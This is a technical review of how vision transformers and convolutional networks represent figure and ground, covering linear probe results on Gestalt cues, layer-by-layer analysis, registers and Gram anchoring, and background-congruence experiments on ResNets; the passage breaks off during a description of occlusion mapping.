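All 25 networks beat these baselines, and 20 score above 90%. The table gives accuracies for five contrasting networks, with all probes trained on photographs.

| | Photographs | Retextured | Surroundedness | Convexity | Parallelism | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.0% | 63.5% | 50.1% |
| DINOv3-L | 97.4% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 53.2% |
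| DINO-B | 97.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 67.2% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| DeiT-3-L | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 61.8% | 53.5% | 51.1% |
| FlexiViT-B | 95.8% | 85.8% | 78.7% | 55.5% | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Spatial prior | 79.8% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 53.1% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Area | 92.4% | 94.4% | 66.0% | 54.8% | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Offset from centre | 92.2% | 90.1% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Overlap with centre | 74.6% | 71.5% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 50.6% |

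BEiT-3-L does as well with unfamiliar surrounded shapes as with the outlines of real objects, so it doesn't seem to need a known surface, a known outline, a typical size or a central position. FlexiViT-B's result is much less convincing. It labels more patches correctly than the spatial prior does, but its information gain is slightly negative (−0.010) because it assigns high confidence to some wrong labels.

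In the convexity images, a parabolic arc divides the picture into two regions, and the region inside the curve counts as figure. The figure covers either 20% to 30% or 70% to 80% of the picture, so half on average. Both regions touch the edge of the picture, so neither surrounds the other. BEiT-3-L has the best score, 73.0%. Most of the other networks also favour the convex side more than any baseline does, but FlexiViT-B's 55.5% is practically the same as the 55.0% baseline for overlap with the centre.

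BEiT-3-L's figure-ground maps for these images are also patchy. Their mean intersection-over-union is 0.593. It would have been close to the accuracy, 0.730, if the probe had always labelled one whole region as figure and the other as ground, correctly or not. In many images, the probe must therefore have labelled part of a region as figure and the rest as ground.

The study tests parallelism with winding stripes of constant width. Only DINOv2-L (65.2%) and BEiT-3-L beat the area rule's 62.7%, so most of the apparent preference for parallel edges could come from simpler cues such as area. However, later layers of some networks favour the stripes more than the layers the study selected using photographs do, which is some evidence against the simpler explanations.

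The symmetry images consist of four columns with curved edges, some of which mirror each other. No network scores above 56.7% on them. Symmetry is also a doubtful cue for people. In monkeys, van Ham and colleagues found that V1 and V4 neurons responded more strongly to figures than to background for the other Gestalt cues they tested, but not for symmetry.

The design of the images may partly explain why surroundedness works so much better than the other cues. A surrounded shape never touches the edge of the picture, whereas the convex regions, stripes and columns all do. In the photographs used to train the probes, the region at the edge is usually ground. A network that tracked only which surface continues to the edge would therefore do well on surroundedness and badly on the rest. That cue would still be general, and arguably a form of surroundedness, but it is simpler than comparing the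 two sides of every contour. Placing each image inside a wide border would help test this explanation.

Surroundedness also cannot be fully separated from convexity, because the outline of any closed shape turns through a net 360 degrees and so must bulge outward more than inward. But the convexity scores are so much lower that convexity probably explains only part of the surroundedness result.

### Readable cues that don't mark the figure

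The July 2026 study also trains new probes directly on each kind of artificial image. These do much better with convexity, parallelism and symmetry, as the lowest and highest accuracies among the 25 networks show:

| Images | Probe trained on photographs | Probe trained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Retextured | 85.8% to 98.6% | 96.4% to 99.7% |
| Surroundedness | 78.7% to 98.6% | 96.7% to 99.9% |
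| Convexity | 55.5% to 73.0% | 87.9% to 97.7% |
| Parallelism | 49.8% to 65.2% | 78.4% to 91.8% |
| Symmetry | 50.1% to 56.7% | 60.7% to 81.8% |

The right-hand column doesn't measure the networks' ability to find the figure, because it can't show which side they represent as figure. A probe trained directly on convexity images learns which side is convex, and its output means "figure" only because the study labelled convex regions that way. If the study had labelled every concave region as figure instead, logistic regression would have learned −w and −b in place of w and b, with exactly the same accuracy. A probe trained on photographs can, at least in principle, show which side the network represents as figure, because photographs of real objects have already determined which direction means figure.

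Geometry helps explain the gap between the direct probe and the photograph-trained probe. Let δ be the average vector of the patches in convex regions minus the average vector of the patches in concave ones. A probe with weights w separates the two kinds of region well if w · δ is large compared with the spread of the vectors along w. The direct probe's w can be fitted to suit δ, but the photograph-trained probe's w is fixed. In a space with 768 or 1,024 dimensions, δ can be large and still lie almost at a right angle to that fixed w. The layer then carries plenty of information about convexity, but almost none of it affects the photograph-trained probe's output.

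The study interprets the gap as a sign that the network doesn't connect convexity very strongly to figure and ground. Another possibility is that the probe didn't learn to use convexity because MSRA-10K photographs offer many easier cues, including size, position and familiar surfaces. A weak additional cue would add little to a probe that already scores 98%. The network could then have a fairly general signal for figure that includes convexity, while the probe uses a slightly different direction that works just as well on photographs. The published scores don't distinguish these explanations.

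Symmetry is a clearer case because at least one kind of network appears to use it for a task other than separating figure from ground. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed masked autoencoders a mirror-symmetric arrangement of dots with one dot hidden. When they moved the hidden dot's visible counterpart by up to 12 pixels along the axis of symmetry, the dot the network drew in the gap moved with it. The drawn dot became fainter when they removed the counterpart or disrupted the symmetry of the other dots. The pixels around the gap stayed the same throughout, so the network must have used the distant dots.

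These are a few illustrated examples, not a large measured sample, but they fit the probe results well. On the symmetry images, the photograph-trained probe for MAE-L scores 50.2% and the directly trained one scores 79.4%. Symmetry evidently helps a masked autoencoder predict what is missing, even though it has almost no effect on the photograph-trained figure-ground probe. A network might treat the two tasks separately because mirror symmetry helps predict hidden content in a background, such as a wallpaper pattern, as much as in a figure, such as a butterfly.

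The direct symmetry scores in the later tables average over uniformly coloured and textured regions, which may also hide a difference between the two. The first version of the study, *Vision Transformers Learn Gestalt-Like Figure-Ground Cues from Natural Images*, reports that the networks encoded symmetry for uniformly coloured regions but not for textured ones.

### Gestalt cues without a figure-ground probe

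The photograph-trained probes depend on thousands of masks, so it's useful to check whether other methods find similar preferences. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and needs no masks. The analysis covered one layer of a masked autoencoder for 1,495 photographs. The first component, the direction of greatest variation, took clearly different values for figure and ground. The masks were used only to colour the histogram of these values, so the separation can't have been learned from them.

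They then looked at the same component in drawings where a convex region competes with a concave one. The convex side had the values typical of figures in photographs. But the drawings included a face and a man, so the network may have responded to familiarity rather than convexity. Adding a margin around the drawing reversed figure and ground in one of the three examples, which suggests that the assignment depends on the whole picture. Three examples are too few to show how general this is. Arnold and Gröbner provide separate evidence of a convexity preference in BEiT, which tends to complete partly hidden shapes into convex ones.

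Li and colleagues also tested the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three black discs with wedges cut out of them. When the wedges line up, people see a white triangle covering the discs, although most of its edges aren't there. In certain attention heads of the masked autoencoder, the activity distinguished the illusory triangle from its surroundings when the wedges lined up, but not when they were misaligned. This is striking because the pixels on either side of the missing edges are identical. But Li and colleagues chose particular heads and reported no success rate.

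Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, more systematically tested continuity, the tendency to see elements along a smooth curve as parts of one thing. They showed seven base-size transformers images containing two identical random blobs, and trained a probe on intact blobs to predict from the vectors of two patches whether the patches belong to the same blob. They then tested the probe on blobs scrambled by either rotating each patch in place or shuffling a blob's patches among their positions. At the best layer, the probe scored 90.4% to 99.0% on intact blobs, depending on the network, and 81.3% to 87.3% on the easier kind of scrambled blob. The gap between intact and scrambled was larger for open curves, at 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points.

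Guessing would give about 50%, so most of the information the probe uses remains after scrambling. For example, nearby patches tend to belong to the same blob, and the probe can use this whether or not the outline is continuous. The drop in accuracy doesn't have to be caused by the loss of continuity. The probe wasn't trained on scrambled images, so it might do worse on them simply because they are unusual.

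A second experiment by Tartaglini and Lepori controls for this much better. They took one patch on a blob's outline and compared two versions of the image, one in which the outline ran smoothly through the patch and one in which they had rotated the patch by 90 or 270 degrees. The patch contains the same pixels in both versions. For each attention head they calculated

S = (attention from neighbours to the patch when aligned) / (attention from neighbours to the patch when rotated)

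and set any value below 1 to 1. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, had high values of S. The effect faded as they slid the aligned patch away from its place on the curve. Similar heads stood out for blobs, open curves and real objects in photographs, with an average correlation of 0.664 between the heads' scores on different kinds of image. Untrained networks had values of 1 everywhere except in the first layer, so training seems to produce these heads.

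Continuity can help a network follow the outline of a dog, which presumably has to happen before the network can tell that the outline surrounds anything. But continuity can't determine which side the outline belongs to, because a contour between fur and grass is equally smooth from both sides. These results therefore concern a step that may come before figure-ground assignment.

A network can also have all these sensitivities without seeing as people do. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) describes a test in which 50 people and more than a thousand models had to recognise objects from disconnected fragments of their outlines. People remained highly accurate even with heavy fragmentation, but most of the models performed near chance. Recognising objects from fragments is harder than labelling patches as figure or ground, but it needs the same ability to join separated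 pieces of an outline. However, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared how people and networks group parts of an image into objects in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, and found that self-supervised transformers align with people. The July 2026 study has no human participants, so it shows only that some of the cues that matter in human vision also matter in the networks.

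### Training objective, size and training images

Figure-ground information appears with every training objective that the July 2026 study covers. The following averages, calculated from the networks' individual scores, show how the objectives differ:

| Training objective | Networks | Photographs | Retextured | Surroundedness | Convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 6 | 97.3% | 90.8% | 87.2% | 60.1% |
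| Image-text matching | 6 | 97.0% | 95.9% | 94.6% | 65.8% |
| Masked-patch prediction | 8 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 65.7% |
| Self-distillation | 5 | 97.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 64.8% |

The study describes masked-patch prediction as the strongest objective overall, but its statistics support this only for photographs, where networks trained this way do significantly better than the image-text networks. In the cue tests, the masked networks are indistinguishable from the image-text and self-distilled networks. The clearest difference is that networks trained on image labels score significantly lower than both the masked and the image-text networks on the retextured and convexity images. On surroundedness, the objectives differ in the overall test (p = 0.028), but no pair differs significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

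Even this difference may have little to do with image labels. The six label-trained networks are three designs in two sizes each. One design, DeiT-3, averages about 94% on both retextured and surroundedness images, while the other four networks average 89% and 84%, respectively. DeiT-3's developers used a different training recipe, with different distortions of the training images and other settings, and something in that recipe seems to matter more than the labels.

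Only two networks in the masked group, both MAE, were trained just to fill in missing patches. The BEiT and BEiT-3 checkpoints, which make up half of the group, are versions that their developers fine-tuned on image labels after the masked training. They include BEiT-3-L, the best network on retextured images, surroundedness and convexity. The study also lists two BEiT-3 checkpoints without this fine-tuning, but omits them from its results tables. EVA-02 learns to predict CLIP's vectors for the hidden patches, so it learns indirectly from captions. The MAE networks score 95.9% (base) and 94.7% (large) on retextured images, and 95.0% and 93.1% on surroundedness. Together with the DINO networks, they show that shape-based figure-ground information doesn't require human labels of any kind, but not that masked prediction is better than the alternatives.

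Larger networks usually do better. The study compares the base and large versions of 12 designs and finds that the large versions do significantly better on photographs, retextured images, surroundedness and parallelism, but not on convexity (p = 0.064) or symmetry (p = 0.519). The improvements are small, averaging about 1.5 percentage points on retextured images and 1.7 on surroundedness. The large version of the masked autoencoder does slightly worse than its base version on retextured images, surroundedness and convexity.

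*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* reports a larger effect of training on image labels, using a different test. Each trial consists of a photograph and two synthetic images that preserve its local textures but scramble their arrangement. The network's answer is the image whose final-layer vector is least similar to the other two, and the correct answer is always the photograph. Masked autoencoders and CLIP networks mostly did better than the 32 people who took the same test with images shown for 0.8 seconds, while most networks trained only on image labels did worse than people. Fine-tuning on image labels lowered the scores of masked autoencoders and CLIP networks.

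This seems hard to reconcile with the success of BEiT-3-L, which had undergone such fine-tuning. But the synthetic-image test uses the final layer, whereas the July 2026 study picks each network's best layer, and a network could lose spatial information near its output while keeping it in its middle layers. The synthetic-image test may also partly measure sensitivity to artefacts. Its two synthetic images come from the same optimisation procedure and probably share artefacts, so a network that detected these could pick out the photograph without being sensitive to the arrangement of the scene.

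*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* reports a more direct test of whether the content of the training images matters. Two copies of a trained masked autoencoder received further training, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on "texforms" made from the same photographs. Texforms keep much of the texture and some coarse form but break up the objects. Both copies then had to fill in a hidden part of a cross. The visible pixels are compatible with two answers. Continuing the nearby edge gives a straight boundary, while matching the visible arm on the opposite side gives another arm.

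The original network's drawings were closer to the symmetric answer, with an average squared error of 0.050 compared with 0.225 for the straight one. The same was true of the copy trained on more photographs (0.073 and 0.269). The texform copy's drawings were closer to the straight answer, with an error of 0.007 compared with 0.247 for the symmetric one. The drawings shifted in the same direction for a circle with lobes, although the original network's bias was much weaker for that shape. Each error is averaged over 72 versions of the shape but comes from a single training run, so it's unclear how much the results would vary across runs.

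This supports the idea that networks get their Gestalt-like tendencies from coherent objects in their training images, not just from the architecture. It doesn't show how the tendencies first arise, because both copies started from a network that already had them. It also isn't evidence about which region the network treats as figure. Li and colleagues also had the two copies complete convex and concave outlines. The photograph copy followed the intended curves better, but the researchers caution that this does not establish figure-ground assignment.

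### How this fits with texture bias

The idea that image networks rely on surface texture and largely ignore shape comes mainly from research on convolutional classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan.

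The same paper shows that this bias isn't built into the architecture. When ResNet-50 was trained on a version of ImageNet with painting-like textures, it relied on shape instead, because the textures no longer reliably indicated the category.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, arguing that making shape and texture compete confounds the measurement. An image of a cat with elephant skin shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict, but the network might use both in ordinary photographs, and the result could depend on how strongly the image expresses each one. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour, one at a time, and measured how much the performance of people and networks dropped. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as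 the curve of an ear, and that newer training methods and architectures, including vision transformers, reduce this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

The July 2026 study presents its results as a challenge to the view that deep networks are primarily texture-driven. The results do challenge that view as a general claim about what networks represent, but they don't contradict the elephant-skin result. Geirhos and colleagues measured the network's final choice of category, while the probes measure whether an internal layer distinguishes the object's region from the rest of the image. A network could locate the cat-shaped region from its outline and still classify it as an elephant because of its skin. A classifier that relies on texture might even benefit from separating the figure first,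 since it could then ignore the texture of the background.

The dispute over convolutional classifiers also concerns a different kind of shape information. Burgert and colleagues' local shape features can be small pieces of outline, and a classifier can add up evidence from many such pieces regardless of how they fit together. Surroundedness depends on the whole outline, because any short piece looks the same whether or not the contour closes. The high scores on the surroundedness images are therefore evidence that many vision transformers combine information over much larger distances than local shape recognition requires. The study tested only transformers (25 of them), so it doesn't establish whether convolutional networks do the same.

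## At which layers of a vision transformer does the separation appear?

On photographs, linear probes usually separate figure from ground best near the middle of a vision transformer. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (July 2026), probe accuracy rises over the first layers, peaks near the middle and in some networks falls again toward the output. The study plots the curves for individual networks but gives only one layer number, layer 12 of 24 in BEiT-3-L.

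In the study's first version, the best layer is at a median depth of about 60% of the network, or roughly layer 7 of 12 in a base-size network and layer 14 of 24 in a large one. The median covers both artificial images and photographs, with separate probes for each kind.

Accuracy can rise over the first layers because attention adds information from other patches to each patch's vector. The vector for a patch in the middle of a dog initially encodes only the fur in that patch and the patch's position. Several layers later, it can also reflect where the fur ends.

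An older comparison, *Teaching Matters* (2023), reached a similar result using attention maps instead of probes. It measured the intersection-over-union between attention and salient objects, and found that every vision transformer it studied distinguishes foreground objects by the early-to-middle layers. The two methods could have disagreed, because attention maps show where information moves rather than what a patch's vector contains. *Teaching Matters* also found that the order in which networks process local and global information depends on how they were trained, so the best layer may differ between networks.

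### Early layers do well only on easy images

Probes on early layers beat chance on photographs but stay near chance on cue-controlled images, probably because early layers carry surface features that correlate with figure or ground in photographs. Even before the first layer, when a patch's vector depends only on its own pixels and position, it helps predict whether the patch is figure or ground. Blurred patches are more likely to be ground because photographers tend to focus on their subject. Plain blue or green patches are also more likely to be ground. These clues disappear when random textures fill both regions.

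The layer at which figure and ground appear to separate depends on how hard the test is. Someone who tests a network only on photographs could conclude that the separation begins almost immediately, but would place it much later after testing the same network on unfamiliar shapes with random textures.

Since a patch can attend to the whole picture from the first layer on, this delay probably has more to do with the number of steps the task needs than with range. For example, a transformer could detect a surrounded region like this:

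1. One layer records the texture of each patch.
2. In a later layer, each patch attends to all patches with the same texture and averages a signal that means "at the edge of the picture".
3. Ground patches now have a high average and figure patches have an average near zero, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

A probe on any layer before step 2 would perform near chance. If the figure had two differently textured parts, the network would need at least one more step to connect them. The July 2026 study doesn't test whether networks work this way, but any method that compares regions has to represent them first.

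Sensitivity to convexity and parallelism may appear even later. For these cues, photograph-trained probes favour the expected side more at some later layers than at the layer where they score best on photographs. The published transfer scores come from that best-scoring layer, so they understate what the probes can do at some other layers.

Picking the best layer on the convexity images themselves would cause the opposite problem. Suppose all 24 layers have a true accuracy of 55% and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 24 scores will average about 57%. In practice, errors on neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the overestimate smaller, but two points matter when the preference for parallel edges is only a few points above chance.

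### How much does a peak mean?

The exact position of the best layer means little if the accuracy curve around it is nearly flat. The validation set in the July 2026 study has 1,000 photographs. Suppose the difference in accuracy between two layers on the same photograph has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference is then 3/√1000, or about 0.1 points, so the study couldn't reliably distinguish layers less than about 0.2 points apart. If layers 10 to 16 of a large network all fell within that range, the best layer could be anywhere from 42% to 67% of the way through, and a different sample of photographs could change which layer scored highest in the same network.

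A test that is too easy also shrinks the differences in accuracy between layers. At 98% accuracy, one layer has little room to beat another, and many of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pictures, according to the first version of the study. Cross-entropy can still show some difference between such layers, but harder images show it more clearly.

The point where the curve rises is often more informative than its peak. One way to define it is as the first layer that reaches 90% of the network's best score:

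onset = the smallest ℓ for which E(ℓ) ≥ 0.9 · max E

Here E(ℓ) is the fraction explained at layer ℓ. DeiT-3-L's best value on photographs is 0.876, so its onset would be the first layer to reach 90% of that, or 0.788. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but if the curve is steep at the onset, changing the threshold moves the onset little. Noise also moves the onset less than the peak in that case, because a small error in the score causes only a small error in depth.

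In the DINO networks, the layers after the peak nearly match it. According to the study's first version, self-distilled networks keep nearly all their figure-ground information through the final layer, while networks trained with other objectives lose more. Comparing networks by their final layers alone would therefore favour self-distillation, even if other networks had represented figure and ground just as well a few layers earlier.

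### Why the division can weaken near the output

Since each layer only adds to a patch's vector, it may seem odd that information about figure and ground ever gets weaker. But a later layer can hide a signal without erasing it. Suppose that the average outputs of a probe for figure and ground patches differ by Δ and that the outputs within each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the groups are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between them and gives

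accuracy = Φ(Δ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 4 and σ = 1, the accuracy is 97.7%. Now suppose that the next layers add something unrelated to figure and ground, which varies along the same direction with its own standard deviation of 1. The total standard deviation rises to √2 and the accuracy falls to 92.1%, although Δ is unchanged. A newly trained probe can avoid this loss if it finds a direction with less interference, so accuracy falls only when the new content gets in the way of all the good directions.

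Training partly explains why a network would add such content. Classification and image-text matching need only one output for the whole picture, so the last layer's patch vectors don't have to stay distinct. Many of these networks also process an extra vector, called the class token, alongside the patches and compute the final output from it alone. The last layer's patch vectors then have no effect on the output, so training doesn't directly constrain them.

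But this can't be the whole explanation. The original DINO also trains through its class token, yet the first version of the July 2026 study groups it with the networks that keep their figure-ground information. In Perception Encoder, an image-text network from Meta, an attention step pools the final patch vectors into the image vector, yet the best spatial features are not in the final layer.

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared, on many tasks, the frozen layers of a network trained to match images with text. The intermediate layers of the largest version, which has 2 billion parameters, rivalled DINOv2-g, a very large self-distilled network, on spatial tasks and AIMv2-3B, a network trained by captioning, on language tasks. The best layer differed from task to task, even among the spatial tasks. Image-text matching had therefore produced good spatial features,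 but testing only the output would have missed them.

Bolya and colleagues then moved these features to the end of the network by "alignment tuning". For spatial tasks, this mostly meant training the network to reproduce its own frozen features at the output. The tuned network achieved a then-record 66.0 box mAP on the COCO photographs, a standard score for finding objects and drawing boxes around them. This is fairly strong evidence that the final layer's weakness came from what it was trained to do rather than a limit of the architecture.

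The first version of the July 2026 study uses the "core" Perception Encoder checkpoints, which had only the original training, and the revised version uses the "spatial" ones, which also had the alignment tuning. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained directly on convexity images, with three other networks for comparison.

| Network | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, base | 92.9% (core) | 95.2% (spatial) |
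| Perception Encoder, large | 92.3% (core) | 96.2% (spatial) |
| BEiT-L | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| EVA-02-L | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| DINO-B | 97.2% | 96.4% |

Both Perception Encoder networks improved while the others got slightly worse. By fraction explained, the large one rose from 24th of 25 to 6th. Both versions of the study use each network's best layer, so moving features from the middle to the end would not alone have changed the scores. The tuning may also have improved the features, but the cause isn't clear because the convexity images changed between versions and the spatial checkpoints take larger images.

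The two Perception Encoder networks in the revised study are also partial exceptions to the claim that none of the 25 networks learned from mask labels. Both are spatial checkpoints, which were tuned partly with SAM 2, a segmentation network trained on masks. This gave them indirect access to mask labels, so their scores shouldn't count as evidence about learning without such labels. The overall result doesn't change if they are left out, since the other 23 networks also show the separation.

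### Background patches that hold global information

Another reason for weak patch vectors is that large networks reuse some patches for other purposes. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) studied patches whose vectors f are unusually long, meaning that their norm √(f₁² + f₂² + …) is large. These patches tend to lie in areas with little information, such as a uniform background. The paper tested how well a classifier could label a whole picture from a single patch vector, chosen at random from either the picture's long vectors or its normal ones. Accuracy was much higher with the long vectors, so they seem to hold more global information. The networks also discarded local information about those patches.

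The paper's explanation is that large, sufficiently trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and use them for storage. One patch of clear sky looks much like the next, so little is lost by overwriting it. The remedy is to add a few extra vectors, called registers, to the input. These correspond to no part of the picture, and the network can use them for storage and discard them at the end.

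*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons that add very large values to them. This finding made it possible to add registers to an existing network without retraining it, with results comparable to those of networks trained with registers. Registers are therefore much more practical for studying frozen encoders.

Registers may also have a drawback. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that if the class token takes global information from registers rather than patches, the network's summary of the picture may no longer line up with its patch vectors. This wouldn't harm a figure-ground probe on the patches, but it would be a problem for someone who uses the class token's attention to find the object, because attention to registers doesn't correspond to any place in the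 picture.

The number of affected patches depends partly on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which compares several architectures, counts the longest 2% of each network's vectors as outliers. This rule makes comparison easy, but it produces outliers in every network, even one whose vectors all have nearly the same length. The researchers therefore also check whether the outliers behave differently by comparing how similar the outliers and the remaining vectors are to other vectors.

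In a grid of 196 patches, 2% is about four patches. If a probe got all four wrong after getting them right before, its accuracy would fall by only 2 percentage points, so outliers alone can't explain a larger drop. They could even raise accuracy, because they tend to lie in the background and a probe could learn to label very long vectors as ground. That rule would be correct on photographs but has nothing to do with the object's shape.

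Cross-entropy is more vulnerable because it can grow with the length of a patch's vector. If the vector is ten times as long as usual and points in the same direction, w · f is also ten times as large, for instance 30 instead of 3. If the patch is really ground and the bias is near zero, this adds about 30 to the sum of errors. Averaged over 196 patches, that is 0.15, three times DeiT-3-L's cross-entropy on photographs (0.051). Training the probe on photographs would discourage such mistakes on photographs, but not on a new kind of image. Rescaling every vector to the same length before training the probe would mostly solve this.

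### Patch vectors can also degrade during training

The self-distilled networks have had a related problem, but it develops during training rather than from layer to layer. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the patch features of large networks collapse during long training runs. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between understanding the whole picture and keeping good features for each part of it. *HERO* (2026), which applies the same training methods to microscope images of tissue, describes how the vector for the whole image keeps improving while the similarities between patches lose the local structure that segmentation depends on.

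DINOv3's remedy is called Gram anchoring. It uses the Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches in a picture. If the rows of a matrix X are the patch vectors, each rescaled to length 1, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ. For 196 patches it has 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries. The training adds a penalty for moving away from the Gram matrix of an earlier checkpoint:

penalty = ‖X Xᵀ − A Aᵀ‖²

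Here A holds the patch vectors from the earlier checkpoint, called the anchor, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. *HERO*, for example, used the network from step 200,000 as the anchor, before the patches had begun to degrade, and trained for another 20,000 steps with a penalty weight of 0.1. The anchor received each crop at 448 × 448 pixels and without colour changes, so that its similarities would be cleaner and more detailed.

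The penalty leaves the patch vectors free to change. For example, if a rotation R turns every vector in the same way, the Gram matrix stays the same, because XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The outputs a linear probe can produce on one picture are the vectors Xw for all possible weights w. This is the same set as XXᵀa for all possible a, so it depends only on the Gram matrix. If a picture's Gram matrix stays the same, a probe fitted to that picture can therefore separate figure from ground as well as before.

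But a normal probe uses the same w for every picture, and the Gram matrix of one picture doesn't constrain how its vectors relate to those of the next. In principle, the network could rotate each picture's vectors differently, so that every penalty would be zero but no single w would work for all the pictures. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about different views of the same scene, and tests two separate properties. "Appearance" is how well a probe can recover attributes of the pixels, and "correspondence" is how well patches that show the same thing match across views.

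The paper compares standard Gram anchoring with a variant whose anchor comes from the original DINO. In base-size networks, the variant substantially improved correspondence but had small and mixed effects on appearance. In large networks, it made appearance easier to decode in the deep layers but didn't consistently improve correspondence. So Gram anchoring doesn't restore everything a patch vector has lost, and its effects depend on network size and the choice of anchor.

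The scores from the July 2026 study are also mixed. Probes trained directly on convexity images do better with DINOv3-L (96.8%) than with DINOv2-L (94.4%), and the same is true for parallelism (91.6% vs. 89.5%). But when the probes are trained on photographs, DINOv2-L does better on both convexity (67.7% vs. 64.0%) and parallelism (65.2% vs. 59.2%). The two networks differ in much more than Gram anchoring, including their training images and patch size, but cleaner patch features evidently don't guarantee a closer link between these cues and figure.

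These remedies also make it harder to explain why self-distilled networks keep their figure-ground information through the final layer. Of the five self-distilled networks in the study, the two DINOv2 networks have registers, the two DINOv3 networks come from a recipe that includes Gram anchoring, and the original DINO has neither. The information could persist because of self-distillation, these additions or both. Testing each layer of a DINOv2 network without registers would help separate these explanations.

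### Choosing a layer

Training a probe on every layer is usually worthwhile, because probes take little compute and testing only the last layer can miss most of what the network represents. With one probe per layer, the 25 networks need 444 probes for photographs alone. The July 2026 study reports that fitting all its probes, including those for the artificial images, took 120 GPU hours.

Comparisons between networks of different sizes should use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, because layer 12 is the last layer of a base-size network but only halfway through a large one. Reporting the absolute layer number also helps. If separating figure from ground takes a fixed number of steps, it will appear at the same absolute layer in both networks, and relative depth alone would make it seem to happen earlier in the large one.

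A researcher who wants to know whether a layer represents figure and ground in general should choose the layer by how well its probe transfers to other kinds of images. One reasonable procedure is to train the probes on photographs, choose the layer using one set of cue-controlled images, and compute the final score on another set. Also reporting results for the layer chosen on photographs shows how much the choice matters. If several layers are tied within measurement error, it's better to report the whole range than a single best layer.

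The right layer also depends on what it will be used for. Combining several layers may produce better masks than any single layer, although it obscures which layer the information came from. The layer that best separates figure from ground is not necessarily the best for deciding which patches belong to the same object. An intervention has to be made early enough for later layers to respond to it, and a probe's accuracy can't show whether a layer is early enough. Arnold and Gröbner therefore look for the internal computations in BEiT that govern figure-ground assignment.

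## Do convolutional networks separate figure from background?

An object's background causes fewer errors in deep convolutional networks than in shallow ones, which suggests that deep networks separate objects from their surroundings to some extent. The July 2026 study probed only transformers, so the evidence for convolutional networks comes mostly from recognition tests and from single-unit experiments that use neuroscience methods.

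### Objects on the wrong background

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, compared networks with 6, 10, 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. All but the 6-layer network were residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, as the layers of a transformer do. All seven had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, without mask labels.

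The researchers made test images by pasting cut-out objects of 27 kinds, including grand pianos, canoes and park benches, onto three kinds of background: plain white, "congruent" scenes where such an object often appears, and "incongruent" scenes where it would be out of place. Forty people took part, and the analysis covers 38 of them. They saw each image for 32 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled pattern, and then clicked on one of 27 names. They made the fewest errors with white backgrounds and the most with incongruent ones.

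The networks also did worse with incongruent backgrounds than with congruent ones, but the difference shrank with depth, and in the deepest networks it mattered much less whether the background was congruent, incongruent or missing. ResNet-6 did better with congruent backgrounds than with white ones, so it must have been using the background as evidence about the object.

Results from adding noise to parts of the image support this. Noise on the object alone reduced recognition only slightly when the background was congruent, but a lot when the background was incongruent. Noise on an incongruent background improved recognition because it hid misleading evidence.

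The effect of depth is less certain than the statistics suggest. Seijdel and colleagues gave each network 38 sets of 243 images, to match the 38 people, and compared how much ResNet-6 and ResNet-152 lost on incongruent backgrounds. Their test statistic was 1,420 out of a possible 1,444, meaning ResNet-6 lost more in about 98% of all pairings of one set with another. But all 38 sets went through the same two networks, so the result is reliable only for those two. The case for depth in general rests on the trend across all seven networks.

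Part of the trend could also come from measuring the loss in percentage points. Suppose an incongruent background always reduces the log-odds of a correct answer by 1. A network that is right 50% of the time would fall to 27%, a loss of 23 points, while one that is right 95% of the time would fall to 87.5%, a loss of 7.5 points. The more accurate network would seem less affected, even though its log-odds fell by the same amount. Deeper ResNets are more accurate, so this probably explains some of the shrinkage. But it can't explain why ResNet-6 did better with a congruent scene than with a white background.

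### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion mapping shows more directly which parts of a picture a network relies on. Seijdel and colleagues slid a grey square 128 pixels wide across each image in steps of 32 pixels. At each position, they recorded the network's score for the correct category, before the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, and calculated

importance = (original score − score with the square) / original score

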